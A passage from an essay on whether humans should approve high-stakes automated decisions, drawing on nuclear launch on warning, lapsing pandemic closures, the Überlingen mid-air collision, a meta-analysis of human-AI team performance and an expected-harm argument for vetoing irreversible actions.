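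The strongest objection to giving up launch on warning is that a first strike might kill the president and cut the links to the submarines that would have to retaliate. A government that gives it up therefore has to spend money on communications that survive an attack and on a clear line of succession. Critics also fear that a president might return to launch on warning in a crisis, when a sudden change would look like preparation to fire. Even then, the country would be no worse prepared for a false alarm in ordinary times than it is now.

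The same idea applies in a milder form to a pandemic. A minister could order testing on arrival, or a closure that lapses after three days, and use those days to check the data. The closure should end unless she renews it with a written reason. Renewals can also become routine, but each one gives someone another chance to notice duplicate sewage files.

### The case for letting machines decide

Sometimes a human decision is not worth protecting, though all these safeguards assume it is. On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The airliner's crew had followed an overloaded air traffic controller's instruction to descend rather than their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The cargo jet was also descending, as its own system had instructed. If both crews had followed their systems' instructions, the aircraft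 would very probably have missed each other. Under international rules, pilots must now follow the system when its instructions conflict with a controller's.

Experiments support the same conclusion for some tasks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI performed, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Two of the experiments show how the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone.

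| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews overruled it in the wrong cases, while people who knew birds better than the AI could tell when its advice was useful. A law that requires human approval everywhere would therefore slow decisions and add errors in tasks where the AI is better than the person. If software eventually recognises sunlight on clouds more reliably than any officer, requiring an officer to confirm each dismissal of a false alarm could lead the officer to overrule a correct dismissal.

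The argument is sound where somebody has measured whether the software or the person judges better. Engineers had tested the collision-avoidance system on a narrow, well-understood problem that needed an answer within seconds, and the researchers who used hotel reviews knew which ones were fake. Nobody has such a record for launching nuclear weapons or for closing a country against an unknown virus, so nobody knows which is the better judge there. Some of these decisions also have no correct answer. A machine can estimate how many deaths a closure would prevent, but people who have to answer to the public should decide how many lost jobs are acceptable to prevent them.

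Irreversible actions provide a separate reason to require approval, even from a person who judges worse than the machine. Suppose a needless nuclear war is 20 times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack. Let q be the chance that a recommendation to launch is wrong. A president who ignored the evidence and refused on the toss of a coin would still reduce the expected harm if

q × 20 > 1 − q

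which is true whenever q is above about 4.8 per cent. A random veto is a terrible safeguard, but it blocks wrong launches as often as right ones, and the wrong ones do far more damage. For an airport closure, where a needless order and a mistaken refusal might be about equally harmful, the coin would help only if the software were wrong more than half the time. There, required approval is worth having only if the minister can tell good recommendations from bad ones. In both cases, a person who always approves prevents nothing.
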